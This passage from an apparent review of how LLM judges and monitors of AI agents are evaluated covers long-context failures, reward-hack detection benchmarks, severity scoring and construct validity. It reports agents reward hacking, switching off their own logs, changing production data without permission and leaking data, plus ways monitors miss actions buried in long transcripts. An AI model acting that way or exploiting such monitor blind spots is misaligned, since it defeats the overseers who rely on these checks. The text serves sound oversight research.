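| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 25.2 |

Llama-3.3-70B had the best score of any model at 4,000 tokens, but at 128,000 it was 44 points behind Qwen2.5-72B. A model's size did not reliably predict how much its score fell on longer inputs. In the full test, Skywork-Critic-8B trailed Llama by 15 points at 4,000 tokens but averaged 55.3% over all lengths, compared with Llama's 49.0%. Qwen3-8B averaged only 38.4%. That result does not support a preliminary experiment on two kinds of task, in which Tang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B did nearly as well on long inputs as models with 70 billion parameters.

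Much of this reordering may come from answers that were missing or in the wrong format. Random guessing would score 50%, so Llama's 36.5% cannot reflect poor judgement alone. If its readable answers were at least as accurate as guessing, at least 27% of its answers were unreadable or missing. Tang and colleagues confirm that judges often failed to follow the required format when the input was long.

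The mix of tasks also changes with length. Across the whole benchmark, safety cases make up 24% of cases at 4,000 tokens and do not appear above 16,000, while questions about a single document rise from 4% of cases at 4,000 tokens to 45% at 128,000. This may be why Qwen2.5-72B appeared to improve. Both problems are smaller in Xu's test because the task was the same at every length, so it is better evidence that length itself can change how monitors rank.

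### What one transcript can reveal

Evidence is harder to find in a longer transcript, but for some questions a single transcript contains none. Suppose a customer asks a service for their delivery address and it replies with another customer's. If the address is plausible, the transcript looks the same as one with a correct reply.

Xu gives a limit on what any monitor can do in such cases. Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts when nothing is wrong and P₁ the distribution when there is a leak. A monitor divides all possible transcripts into a set F that it flags and the rest, which it passes. Its detection rate is P₁(F) and its false-alarm rate is P₀(F), so

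net discrimination = P₁(F) − P₀(F).

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that this difference can take for any choice of F. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Net discrimination therefore cannot exceed TV, and

balanced accuracy = ½ + ½[P₁(F) − P₀(F)] ≤ ½ + ½TV.

A monitor reaches the limit if it flags exactly the transcripts that are more likely to come from a leak than from a clean session. A monitor that answers partly at random cannot beat the limit, because it is an average of deterministic monitors, none of which can beat it. The derivation assumes nothing about the monitor's ability, so the same limit applies to stronger models.

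To test monitors against this limit, Xu built cases with a known TV. Each of 40 personal fields had four interchangeable values. Xu drew two of them at random and tossed a coin to decide which one belonged to the customer, so leaked and correct values had the same distribution and TV was 0. Xu then raised TV by replacing some leaked values with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address. Replacing 40% of the leaked values gives a TV of 0.4, at which no monitor can exceed a balanced accuracy of 70%.

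With TV at 0, the nine models scored about 50%, the best possible result. With TV at 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Xu then instructed the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. For the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, raising net discrimination from 0.18 to 0.68. With TV at 0, the instruction made no real difference (50.3% and 49.2%), consistent with the 50% limit.

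Most of the shortfall therefore came from models failing to identify what to check. Xu found no link between a model's general capability and its shortfall, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one. A ranking of monitors on such a test could mostly reflect which models happened to make the right check without instructions. With TV at 0, any ranking would be due to chance.

Another experiment varied the evidence and the instructions separately, with TV at 0. Under the comparison rule, the monitor was to flag the session if the value differed between the two versions it had. The table gives average balanced accuracy in percent. The last row comes from six models.

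| Evidence | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| Two runs of the same request | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| One transcript and the correct value | 68.2 | 100.0 |

When the monitor had the rule but only one transcript, it had to predict the second run. Its predicted value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, because it usually repeated the value from the first transcript. A real second run helped much more when the monitor also had the rule.

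The best model for one question may fail at another. Xu repeated the experiment for sycophancy, reversing the user's stated opinion in the second run. With two runs and a rule, the models averaged 83.9%, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on leaks but 50% on sycophancy. The rule lowered GPT-4o's sycophancy score from 99% to 89%.

Anyone using a second run also has to decide what to compare, because a model rarely words a response the same way twice. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested value, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean sessions.

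A monitor does not need a second run to catch many kinds of misbehaviour. For example, the agent that switched off its own log left the command in the transcript. Deliberate underperformance is more like the leaks, because identifying it depends on knowing what the agent would have done in other circumstances, but Xu did not test this.

The first version of Xu's benchmark was faulty. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and two frontier models, acting as judges, agreed that the two values in each of the 40 pairs could not be told apart using a single transcript. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the leaked value was the larger, higher or later one. An imbalance this large would arise by chance about three times in 100,000, and a monitor could exploit it by flagging large values without understanding the task.

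Correcting the fault overturned three of Xu's findings. One model had seemed stuck at 50% no matter what help it received, but it reached 79% after the correction. Monitors that had the correct value but no rule fell from an average of 90% to 68.2%, because they had partly relied on the size of the values. The two judges had missed all of this, but a simple count revealed it.

### Several transcripts at once

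Monitors can also learn from transcripts of other tasks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the assessment instead of doing the task. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 transcripts of coding agents, 249 of which contain no reward hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts and software engineers checked them. Six models looked for reward hacks in transcripts shown one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

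GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. This score is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked and one for clean transcripts, although the paper calls it the "Detection Rate". The 45% is a weak result, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 33% if half the transcripts were hacked.

On single transcripts, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 37%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Opus raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. It also gained the most, 34 points, when given transcripts in groups of ten, but the ranking on groups is uncertain. When half the transcripts are clean, a monitor with no false alarms scores at least 33%, so a 34-point gain would put Opus above GPT-5.2's 63%, which Deshpande and colleagues report as the best result. The share of clean transcripts varied between their tests, which may explain the discrepancy.

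The monitors did better with a group of ten transcripts than with one, even though the input was much longer. Added text can therefore help when it gives the monitor something to compare, unlike the unrelated work that Martin and Roger added. Most of the improvement in naming the kind of hack came as the group grew from one transcript to five. The models also named it more accurately when a larger share of the group was clean, which is encouraging for deployment, where most transcripts are harmless.

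Some evidence in a transcript can mislead a monitor. The models often judged an agent's work clean because a simulated user had accepted it. They made the same mistake when the agent openly described its shortcut.

### Agents' transcripts in a mixed benchmark

TRACE is one of eleven datasets that Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined in *RH-Detect*. They tested judges on 5,021 cases from six of the datasets. They asked each judge for the probability of reward hacking and counted 50% or more as an alarm. Two of the six datasets, TRACE and MALT, contain long transcripts of agents using tools. The table compares results on those two with results on the other four, for the five judges that covered all six.

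| | Accuracy, other sources (%) | Accuracy, tool use (%) | AUROC, other sources | AUROC, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1 | 80.2 | 0.978 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9 | 82.5 | 0.978 | 0.902 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9 | 81.2 | 0.958 | 0.847 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3 | 76.2 | 0.913 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6 | 83.0 | 0.805 | 0.871 |

GPT-5 Nano had by far the lowest accuracy on the other sources but the highest on tool use, where it led Gemini by only about five cases in more than 900. Much of this rise in rank comes from the threshold. Nano tends to give high probabilities, and it flagged 35% of clean cases overall. The other four judges gave hacks lower probabilities in the tool-use transcripts, so their detection rates at the same threshold fell by 25 to 28 points.

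By AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, Nano ranks third on tool use, behind Gemini and Qwen. A laboratory that can set a separate threshold for each monitor would do better with Gemini. But Nano's AUROC rose while those of the other four monitors fell by 8 to 12 points, so the threshold does not explain the whole change.

Length may not be the cause either, because the two groups of sources also differ in their tasks, kinds of reward hack and how people labelled them. Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, so even their long transcripts are far shorter than the 800,000 tokens that Martin and Roger added.

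### Remedies

Martin and Roger inserted a reminder to look for dangerous actions after every tool call in the transcript. The reminders helped monitors catch the obvious commands, but not the subtler firewall cases with 300,000 tokens of harmless work both before and after them.

They also ran the monitor repeatedly during a session, each time on everything up to that point. More frequent checks caught more dangerous actions, since an action was then more likely to be recent when the monitor read it. But unless the monitor can reuse its earlier reading, k evenly spaced checks of a session with L tokens require it to read L(k + 1)/2 tokens in total. For ten checks of an 800,000-token session, that is 4.4 million tokens.

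Repeated checks also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions, ten checks could flag up to 10%, depending on how much the flagged sessions overlap. A fair comparison with a single check would therefore hold false alarms per session constant.

Training a monitor on long inputs has given mixed results. Tang and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's average on Long-RewardBench from 38.4% to 62.1%, but its score on the original RewardBench, which uses short inputs, fell by about three points. Some of the gain probably came from the model giving its answers in the right format. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts with inserted commands, and it became much better at finding similar commands but not significantly better on the firewall cases.

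Another approach is to shorten the transcript. Quan and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning and kept its visible actions. This raised the AUROC of a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a different set of cases. GPT-5 Nano stayed at 0.816. The reasoning may have distracted the small judge but given the stronger one useful evidence.

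They also had a model quote the most suspicious passages and then judge only those extracts. Qwen Flash did nearly as well with its own extracts (AUROC 0.958) as with the full transcript, while Nano fell to 0.788. When Nano chose the extracts and Qwen Flash judged them, the AUROC was 0.879, because Qwen Flash could not consider evidence that Nano had left out. A laboratory that uses extracts therefore has to test the extracting model and the judging model together.

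## Judging preference, correctness and severity

A ranking of judges can change with the target, the label a verdict has to match to count as right, even when the prompt and the transcripts stay the same. The target may be the answer people preferred, the objectively correct answer, a category such as the reason for a customer's call, or a severity score. A judge that matches one kind of label well may match another badly. The way people or other models produce the labels can also favour some judges over others.

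### Preference and correctness

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from their 21 judges, using one comparison prompt at temperature zero. The test used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the target is human preference; 350 from JudgeBench, where the target is correctness; and 2,981 from RewardBench. The table gives Cohen's kappa and rank for six of the judges.

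| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.441 (12th) | 0.687 (6th) | 0.880 (3rd) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

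Llama fell 15 places, the largest change, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 14. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between two of the benchmarks.

Norman and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that MT-Bench scores are so close together that small differences cause large changes in rank. All 21 kappas on MT-Bench span only 13.5 points (hundredths of kappa), while those on JudgeBench span 60.4. The second is that the benchmarks measure different things, since a judge can agree with people's preferences without being able to recognize a correct answer.

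The published figures allow a rough test of the first explanation. With 2,391 comparisons, a kappa near 0.45 has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are typically less than 0.7 points apart, so the exact order in the middle of that ranking is mostly chance. But the kappas have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points across the judges, so noise accounts for only about a fifth of their variance. On JudgeBench, noise accounts for about 6%. If the two benchmarks measured the same quality, their scores should therefore correlate at about

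√(0.80 × 0.94) = 0.87.

Spearman's rho is only 0.50 between the MT-Bench and JudgeBench rankings and 0.51 between MT-Bench and RewardBench, but it is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench. Noise on MT-Bench therefore explains some of the reordering but probably not most of it, even if the comparisons are less independent than this estimate assumes.

Scores from OpenAI's models also support the second explanation. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, but 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench. Each model was better than the last at recognizing correct answers but hardly any better at predicting people's preferences. People may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, and they often disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them.

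It is harder to establish that a particular pair of judges switched order. Llama trailed MiniMax by 43 points on JudgeBench, which is too much to be chance, but its 3.5-point lead on MT-Bench could be. DeepSeek led MiniMax by 5.6 points on MT-Bench and trailed it by 17.0 on JudgeBench. Each gap is nearly three standard errors if we treat the results as independent. That would be strong evidence of a reversal if we had chosen the pair in advance, but it is weaker because we picked the pair from 210 possible ones.

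A judge's rank also depends on the measure of agreement. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 ranks sixth by the share of verdicts that match the human label and thirteenth by kappa.

To make the judges comparable, Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. The ranking may be different when the models can reason, especially on JudgeBench's mathematics and coding questions. The restriction also seems to have been uneven. The list of settings shows none for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7, although the text counts MiniMax among the restricted models. From MT-Bench to JudgeBench, GPT-oss rose 6 places and MiniMax rose 12, while DeepSeek, with its reasoning off, fell 10. Some of the reordering may therefore have occurred because some models could still reason and others could not.

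### Consistent but biased verdicts

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be systematically wrong. Norman and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparisons three to five times with 17 of the judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most consistent, with test–retest reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. They also had the strongest position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears.

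To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and calculated

|P(first answer wins) − 0.5|.

A judge that ignores position scores 0 for position bias, because every answer appears first once and second once. Qwen scored 0.192 and Gemini Flash 0.125. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.004, although its consistency, at 0.958, was slightly lower than theirs. The most repeatable of the 21 judges also had the most position bias, so repeatability alone would have been a poor basis for choosing one.

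The order of the answers influenced some judges more when the questions were harder. Reversing the order changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on the harder JudgeBench. For Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. A judge that cannot tell which answer is correct may choose by position instead, which would be one reason Llama did so much worse on JudgeBench.

A monitor that reads one transcript at a time can still have consistent biases, such as treating every deletion as suspicious, even though it cannot favour the first of two transcripts. Repeated runs would not reveal such a bias, so Norman and colleagues' validation protocol checks for bias separately from consistency.

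### Classifying and judging

*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) tests whether good classifiers are also good judges. It compares 13 ordinary language models with nine decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, using data from Dialpad, a contact-centre software company. In six classification tasks, the models chose from a fixed list of answers, for example to identify the reason for a call. They also did two judging tasks, one assessing AI-written call summaries and lists of action items, and the other assessing how an AI agent handled support requests.

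The judging score measures how closely a model's verdicts agree with those of a stronger model, either GPT-6.1-Sol or Claude-Sonnet-5.5. It averages kappas for verdicts and Spearman's rhos for ratings, so 1 would be perfect agreement.

Qwen-3.8-27B was the best classifier, with an average accuracy of 78.6%, but scored only 0.52 as a judge. Gemini-3.8-Flash was second at classification (77.4%) and first at judging (0.60). GPT-5.6-Luna rose from tenth at classification to second at judging, and Gemini-Decision-1 fell from third to tenth. Some of these changes in rank look larger than they are, because the models ranked third to eleventh at classification were within 2.3 points of each other. Across all 22 models, the two rankings had a Spearman's rho of 0.85.

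Changing the reference model made less difference. The rankings of judges under GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude-Sonnet-5.5 had a rho of 0.99, partly because the judges' average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.60, and very weak judges are easy to separate from strong ones under either reference. The order of the top three still changed. Gemini-3.8-Flash came first under GPT-6.1-Sol but third under Claude-Sonnet-5.5, about 0.01 behind two GPT models. If the reference models had favored judges from their own company, the GPT models would have ranked higher under GPT-6.1-Sol instead.

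The winner changed more clearly with the kind of judgement. Each cell in the table shows agreement with GPT-6.1-Sol first, then agreement with Claude-Sonnet-5.5.

| | Rating a response from 1 to 5 | Choosing the better response | Assessing an agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.58 / 0.65 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.64 / 0.48 | 0.73 / 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.37 | 0.78 / 0.74 |
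| Qwen-3.8-27B | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.69 / 0.72 |

Each column has a different leader among these four judges, and each column's leader is the same under both references. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini rated and compared the same responses, so their ranking does not reverse between rating and comparing because of a change in material. However, Gemini leads at choosing the better response by only 0.04 when Claude-Sonnet-5.5 is the reference.

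These scores measure how closely a judge's verdicts match those of the reference model, which may be wrong. The two references agreed with each other at 0.62, less than Gemini-3.8-Flash agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol (0.65). A stable ranking under both references does not rule out errors that they share, and the study has no human verdicts to check the references against.

The task closest to monitoring was rating how well the agent had kept to its guardrails, the limits on what it may do. The ten judges that did best overall all agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol less on this rating than on the other four ratings of the agent's work. JEV, a decision model, had a rho of 0.30 for guardrails and between 0.71 and 0.85 for the rest. GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest rho for guardrails, at 0.68. A laboratory that chose a monitor by its average score could overlook a weakness on guardrails, the one rating it needs.

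In classification, the ranking depended on how often the right answer was "none of these". OpenJev, another decision model, named the right intent for 92.2% of customer requests that matched one on the list, but recognized only 27.1% of those that matched none. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 86.4% and 84.7%. If q is the share of requests that match no intent, OpenJev is more accurate overall when

92.2(1 − q) + 27.1q > 86.4(1 − q) + 84.7q,

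which is true when q is below about 9%. The share in the test was 19%, so Gemini won. A monitor has a similar "none of these" answer, which is that the agent did nothing wrong, and it should be correct for most of the transcripts that a deployed monitor reads.

### Severity scores

Apollo Research, which develops monitors for AI agents, tested 16 models as judges on 2,904 transcripts of coding agents (*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, 2026). It took real coding sessions and had a language model insert a failure into each one. The failures were exposed credentials or personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and other safety and security problems. Each judge read the whole transcript and scored its severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). The prompt gave a rubric and the kind of failure to look for, but not the specific failure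 or its location.

There are two ways to compare a judge's scores with the reference scores. Spearman's rho shows whether the judge puts the transcripts in the right order, which is enough for finding the 50 worst. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score s and the reference score r:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |s − r|.

Absolute error matters if, for example, the laboratory reviews every transcript that scores above 8. A judge that scored every transcript two points too low would have a perfect rho of 1 and an MAE of 2. The laboratory could correct this by lowering its threshold by two points, but only if it knew about the bias.

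A judge can also have a low absolute error and still be useless. In the contact-centre study by Laskar and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B's ratings of responses had an average rho of −0.05 with those of the reference, GPT-6.1-Sol, so they gave no useful information about which responses were better. Yet Gemma's mean absolute error was 0.83 on the five-point scale, smaller than the 0.93 of Claude-Haiku-5.5, whose rho was 0.44. Haiku was much harsher than the reference, while Gemma's ratings were generous and often happened to be close to the reference's.

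In Apollo Research's test, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rho, at 0.90, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest MAE, also 0.90. The second result is less certain because the post elsewhere describes GPT-5.5 as matching Opus 4.8 on absolute error, and its figures for the effect of reasoning imply an MAE of about 0.88 for Opus 4.8, which would put Opus first on both measures. Either way, choosing between these two models by the wrong measure would make very little difference. The two measures differ much more for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose absolute error was similar to that of the small models because it scored moderate and severe failures too low.

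The models also differed in harshness. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score high, while Claude models tended to score low, often identifying a violation but treating it as minor because the work was internal or the agent had only planned the action. Two of the transcripts show how much this can matter:

| | Changed production data without permission | Saved a public website token in a file |
|---|---|---|
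| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

In the first transcript, the user asked the agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline and made changes that would be hard to reverse. In the second, the agent correctly noted that the token was public by design. If a score of 7 or more raises an alarm, GPT-5.5 flags both transcripts and Opus 4.8 flags neither. With a threshold of 5, Opus 4.8 flags only the serious one, while GPT-5.5 still flags both. Apollo Research chose these examples to illustrate disagreement, so they do not show which model is better overall.

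Adjusting the threshold cannot correct every difference in harshness, because some models score minor failures too high and severe ones too low. Error can also depend on the kind of failure. A single judge's rho varied by up to about 0.15 between the five kinds, and its MAE by up to about 0.9. Nearly all judges scored unwanted deletions more accurately than other failures, and most were least accurate on ignored instructions. Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked transcripts well for all five kinds, so the kind of failure matters less for them.

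The reference scores came from several other language models, which scored, reviewed and corrected each transcript's severity, knowing which failure Apollo Research had inserted. The researchers adjusted this process until they agreed with 99 of 100 results that they checked by hand. This suggests that large mistakes are rare, but it is little evidence against a bias of half a point, which would matter because the best models' average errors are only about 0.9.

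Shared errors could also affect the ranking. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agreed with each other more (rho 0.93) than any model agreed with the reference. The two often departed from the reference in similar ways, and so did GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If the models behind the reference scores had the same tendencies as one of these families, the test would count that family's errors as correct. The similarity of errors within a family also explains why averaging models from different companies helped more than repeating one model.

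A judge that rates severity well may not be good at detecting failures. Apollo Research left yes-or-no detection for later work and did not report detection or false-alarm rates. Rank correlation covers the whole severity scale, so a judge can raise its correlation by ordering minor failures correctly even if it misses some severe ones. Only 45 of the 2,904 transcripts had a reference severity of 10, too few to say much about which model best recognizes the worst cases.

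### Cases with more than one reasonable answer

Human labels can also favour the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting labels when more than one answer is reasonable. Tests of judges usually use forced choice, in which human raters choose a single answer. The alternative is a response set, in which raters mark every reasonable answer.

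Suppose raters must decide whether the agent that saved a public token misbehaved. If 30% answer yes, a laboratory that follows the majority will label the transcript harmless. But some of those who answered no may have thought that yes was also reasonable. If p is the share who choose yes and β is the share of the others who would also accept yes, the total share who would accept it is

p + β(1 − p).

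With p = 0.3 and β = 0.3, the total is 0.51. A laboratory should now flag the transcript if its rule is to flag anything that at least half of the raters would accept as misbehaviour, even though no rater has changed their mind. Forced choices alone are not enough to determine β. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, their response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task rules out sets with more than one answer.

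Forced-choice tests can misrank judges when judges and people handle unclear cases differently. For example, the raters and judge A might all consider both yes and no reasonable, but the raters settle on no and judge A settles on yes. The test counts judge A's answer as an error. Judge B, which considers only no reasonable, gets credit for matching the raters' answer, even though its view of the case is further from theirs than judge A's.

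Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, including the fluency of summaries and whether one sentence follows from another. They asked each model for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. The models handled unclear cases very differently. On fluency, estimates of β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

They then used various measures of agreement to select the best judge, and checked how well each choice did at two practical jobs: deciding which outputs to block, and estimating how common a property is. On fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first by one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge ranked first by Cohen's kappa and on the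 practical test.

The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, adds a ninth model and reports that judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The typical loss was smaller. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, assuming values of β within the range they had measured in the models. The study is therefore good evidence that the labelling method can change which judge ranks first, but weaker evidence about how much performance a laboratory would lose by using forced choice with its own raters.

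A laboratory can avoid much of the problem by telling raters how to label unclear cases, or by adding a "maybe" option with a definite meaning. If it already has forced-choice labels, it can ask raters for both a single answer and a response set on a small sample of items to estimate β. In the simulations, judges chosen using 100 such pairs were almost as good as those chosen with full knowledge of how people turn response sets into single answers.

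## Construct validity applied to judges and monitors

Even with good labels, a laboratory has to determine what a high score means. A monitor might score well because it detects misbehaviour, because it handles one answer format well, or because it relies on a clue in the test. Psychologists have studied the same problem in tests of people since the 1950s, and several of their methods apply to monitors.

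### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a measurement. For example, the most repeatable judge in the study by Norman and colleagues was reliable, but its verdicts partly reflected the order of the answers.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on one scale. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, with methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Running a monitor twice with the same prompt and transcripts therefore tests reliability. Rewording the prompt for the second run is only slightly closer to a test of validity, while comparing the monitor's alarms with what investigators later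 found in real incidents is much closer.

A monitor that wins the same benchmark ten times has a reliable lead on that benchmark. The claim that it is the best monitor is about validity, and supporting that claim requires wins on tests built in other ways too.

### From a score to a decision

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to support a claim about a quality that nobody can observe directly. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The two explanations predict different results when the threat is to students' money rather than their grades, so an experiment can distinguish between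 them. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of predicted relationships around a construct its nomological network.

For monitors, the highest detection rate on a benchmark is like the correlation with sweating, and "this model is the best monitor" is like the claim about anxiety. If the model is the best monitor, it should also lead on kinds of misbehaviour that the benchmark left out, and its alarms should point to the bad action rather than a harmless one nearby. If either prediction fails, the claim needs revising, even though the benchmark result still stands.

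A laboratory needs to do this work because it doesn't have thousands of its own transcripts with every act of misbehaviour correctly marked. Real misbehaviour is rare, and some of it goes unnoticed. A monitor also has to catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test score, the rise in the score is evidence for the test, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of ability. A laboratory that tunes a monitor on a benchmark can apply the same check. When Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1, the gains did not clearly carry over to the firewall cases, so they were at least partly specific to the test.

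*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. A benchmark could therefore be good evidence for choosing a monitor to sort alarms but poor evidence for choosing one to guide rollback. Messick describes two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test is too narrow. For example, a benchmark that contains only dangerous commands doesn't test whether monitors catch an agent that lies about its results. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend partly on something other than the construct. This makes a test unfairly hard for some monitors, such as those that struggle with an answer format, or unfairly easy for others. A monitor could have scored well on Xu's first benchmark just by flagging large values, even though two frontier models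 had approved it.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the use. In Messick's example, a test of subject knowledge should not depend much on reading skill, unless the job also requires reading. Likewise, trouble with bulleted lists is weak evidence about a model's ability to notice misbehaviour, but it matters if the laboratory's software accepts only bulleted lists. Messick adds that general evidence for a test may need support from evidence about the setting where the test will be used.

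*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats validation as an argument from a performance to a decision. The tester states each claim in the argument and then checks it. The table applies the argument's four steps to choosing a monitor.

| Step | What the laboratory assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The labels and recorded verdicts are correct | Software could read only half of Phi-4-mini's verdicts under one prompt |
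| Generalization | New transcripts and runs of the same kind would give a similar score | Kev-4B's lead at 4,000 tokens rested on three cases |
| Extrapolation | A good test score means good performance in deployment | Llama-3.3-70B led at 4,000 tokens but was 44 points behind at 128,000 |
| Decision | Using the monitor with the best score gives a good result | The monitor raises more alarms than the team can review |

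A larger test helps with generalization but not with extrapolation. A laboratory that has already tested its monitors on 5,000 synthetic transcripts would usually learn more from 200 real ones than from another 5,000 synthetic ones.

Published benchmarks often leave out much of this argument. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds up to 2024, so the figures for tests of monitors may differ.

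Three of the eight recommendations by Bean and colleagues bear directly on rankings of monitors: measuring the parts of an ability separately, checking whether the answer format affects scores, and reporting uncertainty. They also consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. By the same standard, a benchmark of inserted shell commands supports a claim about finding such commands, but is not enough to support a claim about finding misbehaviour in general.

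### Separating the construct from the method

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A test score alone cannot show how much each contributes. Separating them requires measuring at least two traits, each with the same two or more methods. The table of correlations among these measurements is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose 40 monitors take four tests. Two tests use transcripts with an illogical step and two use transcripts with a missing step. For each kind of error, one test measures whether monitors can detect the error (classification) and the other measures whether they can locate it (localization). The table gives invented correlations across the 40 monitors. The figures in parentheses are correlations between two runs of the same test.

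| | Illogical, classification | Missing, classification | Illogical, localization | Missing, localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illogical, classification | (0.82) | | | |
| Missing, classification | 0.68 | (0.80) | | |
| Illogical, localization | 0.24 | 0.12 | (0.78) | |
| Missing, localization | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.66 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, two tests of the same construct with different methods should correlate clearly above zero. Here they correlate at only 0.24 and 0.20. Second, these correlations should exceed those between tests that share neither construct nor method. They do, but not by much, since the latter are 0.12 and 0.10. Third, they should exceed the correlations between different constructs tested with the same method, which are 0.68 and 0.66. They fall far short. The fourth requirement, that the constructs relate to each other in the same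 pattern under every method, can be checked only with at least three constructs.

A simple model turns these comparisons into estimates. Let G be the share of the variance in scores that all four tests have in common, C the share that comes from the construct and M the share that comes from the method. If these parts are independent and equally large in every test, then

same construct, different method: r = G + C

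different construct, same method: r = G + M

both different: r = G.

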